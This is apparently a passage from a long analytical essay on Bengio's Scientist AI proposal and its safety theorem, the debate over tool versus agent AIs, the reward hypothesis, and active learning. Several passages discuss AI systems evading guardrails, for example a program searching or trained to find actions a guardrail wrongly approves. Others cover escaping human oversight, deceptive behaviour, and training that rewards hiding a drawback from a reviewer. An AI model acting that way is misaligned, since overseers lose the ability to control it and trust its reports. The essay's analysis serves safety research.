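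Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further limits for a public version. Users could ask questions only in the factual format, and could not ask how agents would behave, because the system would imitate an agent if asked, for example, what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. If the developers strictly enforced the second limit, the system would refuse many questions people would pay to have answered, such as how a competitor will respond to a price cut.

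### What the 2026 theorem proves

Training never produces the ideal reasoner, so every real Predictor will make errors. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance that these errors make a Predictor dangerous. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. The argument is meant for harms that no single error would cause. For example, to escape human oversight, a system would probably need to misjudge many safety questions in ways that fit together.

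The researchers sort all possible Predictors into bands by their *loss*, the score that training tries to reduce, which here measures the distance from the ideal reasoner's answers. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be a limit on how many times training can multiply the share in a band. Then, at every stage of training,

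probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The dangerous share of each band starts at R or less, and training multiplies it by at most C, so it never exceeds C × R. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and it is useful only if C × R is small. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly. To argue that R is tiny, they use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

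They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent. But the illustration is convincing only if they nearly are, which seems doubtful. A network that wrongly learned that people who make jokes are never at risk could make thousands of the errors for that one reason, and its chance of making them all might be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The researchers accept a version of this problem in an appendix, where they say that their estimate of R can fail if the dangerous errors belong to a kind that is common among networks and barely affects the loss.

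They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards harm. This removes the most obvious way for C to be large, but dangerous errors could still happen to correlate with something training favours. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among models with similar losses. The search would refute the claim that such Predictors are rare if it found many, but finding none would not prove the claim.

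The theorem does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, mistakes that come from too little data, or agents that engineers build around the Predictor. Its definition of danger also relies on the ideal reasoner's estimates, so if the records contain little evidence about a hazard, the ideal reasoner may overlook it and the system would still count as safe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio put the protection he has in mind at about 99.999%, and only against deceptive behaviour. That figure depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a working system.

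### Cost and capability

Bengio does not expect a Scientist AI to cost much more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. Developers could use the same kinds of network, the same raw text and the same methods of adjusting the network, and would change only the labelling and the training objective. His estimates for the different uses of the system vary a great deal:

| Use | Cost, according to the interview | Mathematical guarantee |
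|---|---|---|
| Guardrail made by retraining an existing model | Much cheaper than training from scratch | None |
| Second full model that checks an existing agent | About double the computing power | Only if developers train it from scratch |
| Agent built on the Scientist AI | Computing power similar to that of the leading models | LawZero's goal, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it |

The doubling was Wiblin's estimate, which Bengio called "roughly right". Bengio also said that a guardrail might need less computing power than the agent it checks, because it specialises in predicting harm. This is in tension with his warning that a clever agent can find the gaps in a simpler guardrail. The doubling covers only the cost of building the second model. Running it adds further costs, because the scaffold needs an estimate of harm with and without each action, and each estimate may involve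 averaging over several explanations.

LawZero could not pay for the full agent on its own. Bengio said it had raised about 35 million US dollars from philanthropy and expected to have hundreds of millions soon, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He hopes a small demonstration will persuade companies or governments to fund one.

Bengio expects no loss of capability and perhaps a gain. One reason is that the Predictor has to check each step of an explanation, whereas an ordinary model can give reasoning that sounds plausible but does not support its answer. Another is that a model should cope better with changed circumstances if it has learned causes. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both. If a town banned ice cream, a model that had learned only the correlation would predict fewer drownings, while one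 that had learned the effect of the weather would not.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also argues that the new format loses nothing in principle. A user could take the beginning of a text and ask, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with it. Together, the answers would reproduce an ordinary language model's predictions. A good enough Predictor would therefore contain the same knowledge, though the argument doesn't show that training would instil it as efficiently. The researchers say they have not tested the claim.

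Wiblin was sceptical for a different reason. If the method made models more capable, he would have expected AI companies to be investing in it already. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too absorbed in competing with one another to consider a new approach. Both explanations could be true whether or not the method works.

Bengio described two experiments that would provide better evidence. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain an existing model with the new method and measure how honesty and ability changed during training. In early trials, most of the publicly available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little retraining of any kind, probably because their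 makers had fitted them too closely to those tests. A drop in scores would therefore be weak evidence that the new method itself reduces ability.

LawZero's July 2026 paper reports no results from either experiment, and the plain-language account that followed it still describes the assumptions as needing tests. So no one has yet shown whether a Scientist AI can match an ordinary model of the same size.

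A less capable version might still find buyers. Wiblin suggested banks and armed forces, which are wary of agents that occasionally do something disastrous, and Bengio agreed that these would be natural first customers. Such customers might not mind much that an agent would be more capable, because they would not have dared to use one anyway.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Tallinn described a "master" program that turns a predictor into an agent to show a problem with tool AIs, and Bengio has included the idea in his plan. Someone with an honest Predictor can ask how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. A few lines of code can then compare the possible actions, carry out the best one and repeat the process.

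Suppose a delivery firm wants a van to arrive by nine o'clock and refuses any route with more than a 0.5% chance of a serious accident. The Predictor returns these estimates:

| Action | Chance of arriving by nine | Chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 70% | 0.1% |
| Take the tunnel | 80% | 0.1% |
| Speed past the school | 95% | 2% |

The program chooses the tunnel. If a programmer deletes the limit on accidents, the same program with the same Predictor sends the van past the school. The Predictor's answers were honest both times, and only the code around it changed. Bengio acknowledges that anyone could remove the guardrail, and he looks to governments and treaties to deal with that danger.

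A guardrail is also more likely to approve something harmful when a program uses it to search through many actions than when a person asks it a few questions. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, at random. A person who proposes ten harmful actions has about a 1% chance of getting at least one approved, while a program that proposes a thousand has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A program trained to get past the guardrail would have an even higher chance, because it would learn which harmful actions the guardrail wrongly approves.

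Bengio's answer is to train the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts harm together, in one network. Developers could then keep the first part from optimizing hard where the second is unreliable. The system would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject an action when its estimate of harm was too uncertain. He said the same kind of mathematics could provide guarantees for such an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, however, he and his colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work.

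This makes it hard to claim that a tool will stay a tool. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a user has no way to give the Scientist AI a drive to intervene in the world. That may be true of the Predictor, but a user who can put it in a loop doesn't need to give it that drive. Banning questions about agents might not help, because a question about traffic, such as "Will the van arrive by nine if it takes the tunnel?", can still be used to choose an action. To keep a capable predictor as a tool, its owner would have to control who can use it, how often, and what other software they connect to it.

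If a short program can turn a good predictor into a useful agent, buyers' preference for agents doesn't show that developers must use RL to train systems to pursue goals. A company could sell the agent and keep the predictor inside it free of goals. This works only if the predictor has learned enough about practical tasks. Wiblin recalled that very knowledgeable models had struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Bengio would train the Predictor on records of what various agents did and what happened next, without rewarding it for its own successes.

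### Whether there is time

Wiblin's most practical objection was that the approach may come too late. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ordinary agents, and he doubted that they would have attention to spare even for a good experimental result. He also explained why some safety researchers prefer to improve existing methods. If quick fixes could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, a perfect new design that arrived afterwards could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points.

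Bengio replied that the world should try both, since his programme would cost a small fraction of what the companies spend. He regards even a 1% risk of everyone dying as unacceptable, and he doubts that fixes to current systems will keep up as capabilities grow. He also wants a plan that is useful however much time is left. LawZero would first release its method for labelling data and a guardrail made by retraining an existing model. The guardrail could reduce the risk from ordinary agents, giving LawZero more time to build the agentic version, which he thought might take "more years than months".

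This is a good argument for funding the work, but a weaker one for expecting the full design in time. The version that could arrive soonest lacks the mathematical guarantee that sets the proposal apart, though it might still be useful. Wiblin understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself, and he thought that a less intelligent guardrail trained differently would at least be an independent judge. It would be only partly independent if LawZero started from a model that another company had trained in the usual way.

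### Where the positions part

Gwern and Bengio disagree less about computation than their conclusions suggest. The Explainer chooses what the Predictor should consider, and Gwern expects choices of that kind to make a system more intelligent. Bengio objects to training a system on the effects of its answers. They therefore disagree about whether a system can learn as much from records of what others did as from its own attempts. If it can't, a Scientist AI will fall behind wherever the useful records don't yet exist.

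Bengio concedes part of this. He treats making the best prediction from the available data and choosing which data to collect next as separate problems. A good Predictor could estimate how much an experiment would reveal, but something else would have to decide to run it. Karnofsky would mostly leave that decision to people, while Bengio would eventually let an agent make it, with a guardrail to reject dangerous experiments. A guardrail is much faster than a person, but in Bengio's design it is part of the same network that proposes the experiment, so a single error could affect both the proposal and the check.

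Karnofsky's tools and an agentic Scientist AI also face different market pressure. Gwern's prediction that users of agents will overtake everyone else applies to Karnofsky's tools because they give up speed by design. It applies to an agentic Scientist AI only if the training rule or the guardrail noticeably reduces performance. LawZero's planned comparison of small models would start to measure the training rule's effect, but nobody can measure the guardrail's effect until somebody builds the agent.

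## Whether every problem can be written as a reinforcement-learning problem

Gwern also has a more general reason for expecting agents to win, which doesn't depend on comparing working systems. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* ends its summary with the claim that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". This is nearly true if RL is defined broadly enough, but under that definition it gives very little reason to think that a system that only predicts is a poor substitute for an agent.

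### Classification as a one-step decision

Naming the species in a photograph, with 1,000 species to choose from, can be written as a reinforcement-learning problem. The photograph is the state, and naming a species is the action. The program earns a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 for any other, and then the task ends. The policy with the highest average reward is the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. In their 2004 chapter *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised task can be converted in the same way, with smaller errors earning larger rewards. They add that it is unclear why anyone would want to do this, because the new problem is harder.

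A supervised learner gets the right name with its first photograph and can adjust towards it at once. An RL learner that starts by guessing at random among the 1,000 names is right 0.1% of the time, so it needs about 1,000 tries on average to earn its first reward. It has a 37% chance of earning nothing in its first 1,000 tries (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Each wrong guess rules out only one name for that photograph, leaving 999 others. The right name provides about 10 bits of information, while the reward for a random guess provides about 0.011 bits on average.

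The gap narrows as the learner improves. Let p be the probability that the system gives to the right name. Supervised training usually pushes up ln p, while RL pushes up p itself, which is the average reward. By ordinary calculus,

slope of p = p × slope of ln p.

For a given photograph, the average RL adjustment therefore points in the same direction as the supervised one but is only p times as large. It is a thousandth of the size when p is 0.001 and almost the same size when p is close to 1. RL therefore takes much less training for a system that already gives the right answer fairly often.

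Theorists have a more general measure, *regret*, which is the total reward that the best single option would have earned minus what the learner earned. Suppose a learner picks one of N options in each of T rounds, and the rewards, between 0 and 1, may vary from round to round in the worst possible way. With *full feedback*, the learner finds out after each round what every option would have paid, and the best methods keep regret to the order of √(T ln N). With bandit feedback, which reveals only the reward of the option tried, the order is √(TN). To reduce the average regret per round to a small amount ε, the learner needs roughly

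(ln N) / ε² rounds with full feedback, or N / ε² rounds with bandit feedback.

The second number is N / ln N times the first. With 1,000 options, bandit feedback therefore requires about 145 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. These formulas describe a search for one best option, whereas a classifier needs a different answer for each photograph. The factor of 145 shows how quickly the gap can grow with the number of options, but the factor for a particular classifier might be larger or smaller.

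### What each kind of learning looks for

A learner doesn't have to try worse options when the right answers are available. Barto and Dietterich see RL as the method for tasks where people can't supply examples of good behaviour but can score attempts. They compare it to looking for a place with good phone reception. The signal bars show how good the reception is where you are standing, but not where to go, so you have to walk around, and you can only learn that one spot is better than another by trying both. By contrast, someone looking for Adam Smith in a telephone directory recognises the name on finding it and can stop.

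They argue that no general conversion turns RL into supervised learning, because supervised learning is meant to be accurate across all the data, while RL is meant to find the best action. Suppose the bridge really takes 20 minutes, the tunnel 24 and a ferry 40. If the forecasts are 10, 14 and 90 minutes, they are badly wrong, but the van still takes the bridge, which is the fastest route. If they are 23, 22 and 40, they are nearly right, but the van takes the slower tunnel.

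Problems that require a chain of decisions add another difficulty, because recordings of experts don't show how to recover from mistakes. A program that learned to steer by copying a good driver would not have learned what to do once two wheels were off the road. Barto and Dietterich conclude that supervised learning can't solve such problems even with a perfect teacher. That seems a little too strong, because designers who can foresee the mistakes can sometimes supply the missing examples. Barto and Dietterich also mention ALVINN, an early self-driving project whose developers generated artificial examples of a car that had left the road. They allow that researchers disagree about the definitions and that modern methods blur them.

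### The reward hypothesis

The goal in classification has an obvious score. Whether every problem can be written as an RL problem depends on whether every goal has a score. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Researchers now call this the *reward hypothesis*.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different and bolder hypothesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. A squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Maximizing even a trivial reward, such as 1 for every round pebble collected, might require an agent to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually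 run a pebble-collecting company.

The pebble argument is persuasive about which abilities a very successful collector would need, but much less informative about how a system could acquire them. An agent that begins by moving at random might pick up a few pebbles for years without discovering that companies exist. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful RL agents in rich environments will develop such abilities in practice, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

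Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is the wrong kind of reward. People and animals have several aims that conflict, and a weighted sum of them can miss good compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety 1 − w, the routes earn

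10w, 10(1 − w) and 4.

With any choice of weights, one of the first two routes earns at least 5, so the third never has the highest weighted score. But a manager who judges each route by its worse score would choose the third.

This example shows a problem with weighted sums, but a single number can still work if each trip earns the lower of its two scores. This no longer works when the manager cares about totals over several trips. A fast trip followed by a safe one totals 10 for each aim, so the lower total is 10, but rewarding each trip by its lower score would give 0 + 0 = 0.

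Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason for using several rewards, which holds even if a single number can express every goal. An agent that records speed and safety separately can adapt almost immediately when its manager's priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the combined score has to learn again. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including acquiring knowledge and imitating others. Their alternative still maximizes reward, but uses several numbers instead of one, so it does little to support the case for systems that aren't trained on rewards at all.

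### When a single number is enough

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what follows if a goal is a set of preferences between histories. A history is the full sequence of what an agent observes and does. Because the results of actions are uncertain, the preferences also have to cover gambles between histories.

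They then ask when a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the most recent observation and action, can express those preferences. Their answer is that it can if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, you prefer one or are indifferent | Someone cannot compare a gain in justice with a gain in mercy |
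| Transitivity | If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C | A committee's votes go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into A and B doesn't change which you prefer | A firm has to meet a limit on its average emissions |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in punctuality is worth any risk of a crash |
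| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ that depends only on that experience | The van must use a different crossing in the evening from the one it used in the morning |

The first four conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem shows that anyone who meets them acts as if maximizing the average of some number, called *utility*. The fifth lets that number build up one step at a time. If u is the utility of a history and t is an experience placed before history h, then

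u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Here r(t) is the reward, and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the weight on everything that comes afterwards.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Anyone who writes a goal as a reward makes this assumption, perhaps without noticing, and so rules out incomparable values. A reward also can't represent circular preferences, which look like a mistake in one person but arise easily in groups. Suppose three managers rank a van's possible crossings, from best to worst, as bridge, tunnel, ferry; tunnel, ferry, bridge; and ferry, bridge, tunnel. Two of the three prefer the bridge to the tunnel, two prefer the tunnel to the ferry, and two prefer the ferry to the bridge. A reward that matched these majority preferences would have to rank each crossing above itself.

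*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) handles such cases with a *Markov decision contest*, which scores one choice against another instead of giving each its own reward. Any problem in the standard RL framework, the *Markov decision process*, can be rewritten as a contest by scoring each pair of choices by the difference between their rewards. A contest with circular preferences can't be rewritten as a Markov decision process, so by this measure the standard RL problem is a special case of the contest.

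A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose a firm wants the highest profit, but its vans may emit at most 100 units on average:

| Choice | Expected profit | Expected emissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 6 | 100 | Yes |
| Diesel | 10 | 150 | No |
| Coin toss between hybrid and electric | 5 | 75 | Yes |
| Coin toss between diesel and electric | 7 | 100 | Yes |

The firm prefers the hybrid to the diesel, but if each has the same chance of being replaced by an electric van, it prefers the gamble with the diesel. A firm that maximized the average of a single reward could not have both preferences.

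The rule against risking a crash to arrive on time violates the continuity axiom. If the penalty is 1 for arriving late and 1,000,000 for crashing, the agent will accept a crash risk of just under one in a million to avoid being late. A larger penalty for crashing lowers the acceptable risk, but no finite penalty makes it zero. This failure is less serious in practice than in theory, because most firms can probably tolerate a small risk, and following the rule literally would keep every van in the garage.

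### A task that no reward on the current state can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already given simpler examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express. One has two states and two actions, and requires only that the agent choose a different action in each state.

Suppose a van crosses the river every morning and every evening, and its owner wants it to use each crossing once a day. The choice of crossing doesn't affect what happens later, because the van is back at its depot either way. The system sees only whether it is morning or evening. Let m_B and m_T be the total morning rewards for always choosing the bridge or the tunnel, and let e_B and e_T be the evening totals. There are four policies:

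| Morning | Evening | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Tunnel | m_B + e_T | Yes |
| Tunnel | Bridge | m_T + e_B | Yes |
| Bridge | Bridge | m_B + e_B | No |
| Tunnel | Tunnel | m_T + e_T | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to the same sum as the two unacceptable ones:

(m_B + e_T) + (m_T + e_B) = (m_B + e_B) + (m_T + e_T).

If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, v, their totals sum to 2v, and so must those of the two unacceptable policies. Neither unacceptable policy can earn more than v, so each must earn exactly v, and the reward fails to rule them out. Even the weaker requirement that both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones can't be met, because the two pairs have equal sums. Giving less weight to later rewards only rescales the terms.

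A reward for taking the bridge in the morning and the tunnel in the evening, for example, can make the system follow one of the two acceptable policies, which would often satisfy the owner. But a Markov reward can't express that the two acceptable policies are equally good and the other two are worse.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. For each setting in a series of tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward could single out each set. In nearly all settings, at least some of the sets had no such reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results how many useful goals no reward can express. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient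 procedure that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

Another of their results, which matters more for building agents, is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. It may therefore be impossible to design a suitable reward without knowing where the agent will operate.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

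The van's task becomes easy if the evening state includes a record of the morning's crossing:

| Situation | Reward for the bridge | Reward for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0 | 0 |
| Evening, after the bridge | 0 | 1 |
| Evening, after the tunnel | 1 | 0 |

A policy now earns 1 on each day it uses both crossings and 0 on each day it repeats one. The earlier proof no longer applies because the morning's choice now affects the evening's state.

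Bowling and colleagues show that the same repair works in general. If your preferences meet the first four conditions, every history has a utility, and you can reward each step by the amount it adds:

reward for a step = utility after the step − utility before it.

When the agent adds up these rewards, everything cancels except the utility of the whole history. The fifth condition is no longer needed, so the reward hypothesis holds for every goal that meets the other four.

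This version of the hypothesis is much less useful. The reward may depend on the whole history, so the agent or whoever rewards it may need to remember all of it. Two crossings a day produce about a million possible records after 10 days (2²⁰) and about a trillion after 20 (2⁴⁰). An agent that treated each record as a separate state would almost never see the same one twice, so it would learn nothing reusable. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. This version also assumes that somebody can already assign a value to every possible history, which may be most of the work of solving a hard problem.

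Often a little memory is enough, as with the van. Engineers can use a *reward machine*, a small program that tracks a few relevant facts about the past and calculates the reward from them. In a mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine records whether the agent collected gold or platinum and later gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. Standard RL methods then work. Ordinary reward machines can't represent rewards that vary by chance, so the paper extends them to do so.

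Accounting for risk often requires memory too. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its score is the average total minus λ times the variance, which measures how much the total varies. Always adding 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding the number it didn't receive always gives a total of 1, with no variance. The second policy scores higher when λ is above 2, because 1.5 − 0.25λ is then less than 1, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number.

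*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the same idea for agents that copy an expert's attitude to risk. Searching every policy that depends on the full history is intractable, so the method bases the agent's choice on its current state, the step it has reached and its total reward so far. Some problems remain however much the agent remembers, such as the managers' circular preferences. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the limits of Markov rewards for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

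### Reinforcement learning written as prediction

Researchers have also done the reverse and turned parts of RL into ordinary prediction. In the simplest approach, which Barto and Dietterich describe, each attempt provides a training example. The input is the situation and the action taken, and the output is what happened next and the reward. A supervised learner builds a model of the environment from these examples, and a separate program uses the model to work out the best policy. Barto and Dietterich judged in 2004 that such methods usually needed the fewest exploratory attempts but scaled badly to very large problems. This is close to LawZero's plan for an agent, in which the Predictor forecasts outcomes and a scaffold chooses actions.

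A second approach, which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published in 2003, treats choosing an action as a classification problem. The program samples situations, tries every available action in a simulator, and labels each situation with the action that led to the best result. An ordinary classifier learns from those labels, and the program repeats the process with the improved policy. The labels still come from trial and error in the simulator, so the simulator must be reasonably accurate.

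*Decision Transformer*, a system from 2021, trains on recordings of earlier behaviour and needs no new trials. It uses the same kind of network as a language model. Before each recorded action, the training data include the amount of reward still to come in that recording. The network learns to predict the action from this number and the events so far. To use it, you enter a high reward, and the network predicts the next action.

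This can go wrong when good results were a matter of luck. Suppose the tunnel takes 10 minutes on one morning in ten and 60 minutes on the others, while the bridge always takes 20. If you ask what drivers did on trips that took 10 minutes, the right prediction is "took the tunnel". But the tunnel averages

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 minutes,

so following the prediction would be a poor decision. A predictor could support the right choice from the same records if you asked for the average time of each crossing instead.

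Silver and colleagues argue that offline learning, which uses only existing records, may be enough only for problems that the records already largely solve. For example, a system probably couldn't learn to build a nut-harvesting machine from a large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts. This seriously limits how far prediction can replace trial and error, though how much depends on how well a system can combine what it has learned from different records.

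Gwern cites Decision Transformer in support of a broader view of RL. Gwern was struck by how well the language model GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text, and counts such imitation as a form of RL from a fixed batch of data. This broader definition makes it easier to say that every problem is an RL problem, but makes the claim less useful to supporters of agents, because a query-answering system trained only on recorded text would also be a product of RL.

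### Why this doesn't show that agents are better

A problem can be accurately described as an RL problem even when RL is a wasteful way to solve it. For example, you could treat sorting a list of names as an RL problem, with a reward of 1 for the correct order, but there is little reason to train a system that way because programmers already know quick methods that always work.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a notation for preferences about behaviour. Different rewards can express the same preferences, just as two differently worded sentences can report the same event. Researchers like Markov rewards largely because they work well with existing methods for planning and learning. Abel and Ho consider the search for other ways to express goals mostly unfinished. If rewards are a notation, being able to express a task with them tells us little about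 which training method will learn it fastest.

Bowling and colleagues suggest that if the reward hypothesis is true, a system that could achieve everything people mean by goals would have to maximize reward, at least implicitly. A route planner that always finds the quickest road implicitly maximizes a reward, whether its makers used RL or wrote the search by hand. Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis likewise doesn't specify how the agent works inside. Their case for learning by trial and error is a separate conjecture, which the hypothesis doesn't prove.

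The RL framework also neither requires nor rules out human supervision. Silver and colleagues define the environment as everything outside the part of the system that makes decisions, so it can include people. For example, a medical system's action could be to write advice that a doctor may reject, with the patient's recovery as the reward. This is an RL problem even though the system never treats anybody. Karnofsky's tools fit the framework as well as Gwern's agents do, so it can't be a reason to prefer one to the other.

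It does show what training might do to a supervised system. Suppose one proposal would earn a reward of 10 if a reviewer approved it but has a 50% chance of approval, while another would earn 8 and has a 90% chance. If rejected proposals earn nothing, the average rewards are 5 and 7.2, so training will favour the second. This helps when the reviewer rejects proposals for good reasons, but it does harm when the system can raise its chance of approval by hiding a drawback, which is one reason LawZero doesn't want to train its Predictor on the consequences of its answers.

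Gwern concedes that RL is rarely the best method but still holds that "every sufficiently hard problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem". Barto and Dietterich's account partly supports this. On the hardest problems, nobody knows the right answer or can therefore supply labelled examples, but people may still be able to score an attempt. Barto and Dietterich cite playing chess at master level and running a national power grid.

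These two examples call for very different amounts of autonomy. A chess program can practise against itself and then suggest moves for a person to play. A program learning to run a power grid could also practise in a simulator, but this would help only where the simulator behaved like the real grid. Where it didn't, either the program or an engineer following its suggestions would have to try things on the real grid.

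## Whether choosing its own data and experiments makes a system learn faster

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects a learner to need far fewer experiments if it chooses them itself. This matters when the experiments have to be run on a real system, such as a power grid. The reduction is enormous on the simplest problems, but the evidence from harder ones is mixed.

### Finding a threshold

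Suppose a glue fails above some temperature, and you want to find that temperature to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each test shows only whether the glue held at one temperature. After n tests at random temperatures, the closest test on each side of the threshold will be about 1/n away on average, so you need about 1,000 tests.

If you choose the temperatures yourself, you can start at 0.5. If the glue holds there, the threshold must be higher, so you try 0.75 next. Each test halves the remaining range, and ten tests reduce it to

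1 / 2¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024,

which is just under 0.001. In general, an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. For an accuracy of one in a million, that means a million tests or 20.

Theorists usually assume that the learner starts with a pool of unlabelled examples. *Activized Learning* (2011) shows that, in the threshold problem, a learner with m such examples can request only log₂(m) + 1 labels, or about 11 for 1,000 examples, and do as well as if it had all m labels. The learner still needs the 1,000 examples, so the method helps most when examples are easy to collect and labelling them takes a lot of work. In speech, for example, marking every sound in one minute of recording can take nearly seven hours, according to Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010).

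### Where the saving shrinks

Now suppose the glue sets only within a narrow band of temperatures. A failed test rules out that temperature but doesn't show whether to look higher or lower. Dasgupta's 2005 paper *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* proved that no method of choosing tests avoids this problem. If the band could be any one of 1,000 equal slices of the temperature range, you have to test about 500 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

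Once a test lands inside the band, halving quickly finds both edges. A band that covers a tenth of the range takes about 10 random tests to hit and at most about 20 more to measure. This kind of problem can therefore take about 30 tests or many hundreds, depending on how wide the band is. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses it to show that a helper who can point out a counterexample may be exponentially more useful than one who only labels the points the learner picks. A chemist who remembers one temperature at which the glue set could save hundreds of tests.

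Most kinds of rule that theorists study resemble the band more than the threshold. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, observe that for most of them, choosing examples is essentially no better in the worst case than learning from random ones, even when every label is correct. They measure the difficulty by the *star number*, the largest number of points such that each could be the only exception to the same starting rule. It is 2 for thresholds and unlimited for bands. If you know that the band covers at least a tenth of the range, the star number falls to between 20 and 22, and it becomes possible again to learn from far fewer labels by choosing examples.

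Wrong labels cause a different problem. A single wrong result early in a halving search sends it into the wrong half for good, so the learner has to repeat tests to guard against this. Let ν be the error rate of the best available rule, and ε how close to that rate you want to get. When noise is high, Hanneke and Yang's results imply that the number of labels grows roughly as

ν / ε² for random examples, and ν² / ε² for chosen ones.

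If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and you want to come within 0.001 of it, these formulas give 100,000 without choosing and 10,000 with it, ignoring constants. Choosing still saves a factor of 1/ν, which is 10 here, but the saving no longer grows as you demand more accuracy. Hanneke and Yang proved that problems like the band get this saving too, so high noise makes the hard and easy problems more alike.

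Letting the system decline to classify cases where either label is almost equally likely can recover the larger saving. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives an efficient method for this, which again needs exponentially fewer labels than learning from random examples. This suits a system that answers people's questions, because they can deal with the doubtful cases themselves. However, the theory still lags well behind practice. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gave the first rigorous analysis for decision trees, which are far simpler than neural networks.

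### Results with real data

In one of Settles's examples, a simple program learned to tell articles about baseball from articles about hockey. It was right 81% of the time when it requested labels for the 30 articles it was least sure of, compared with 73% when the 30 articles were chosen at random. Settles reports that this method, called active learning, reduced the number of labels needed in most published studies, but warns that researchers may be less likely to publish failures. A few studies had found it worse than random choice.

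Active learning has done less well with deep neural networks, which have many layers. Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, rebuilt several recent methods for classifying images and tested them under more realistic conditions. When the network could also learn from the unlabelled images, the methods did much better but barely beat random choice. In the tables of *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (2022), most methods score within about three percentage points of random choice on standard image tests.

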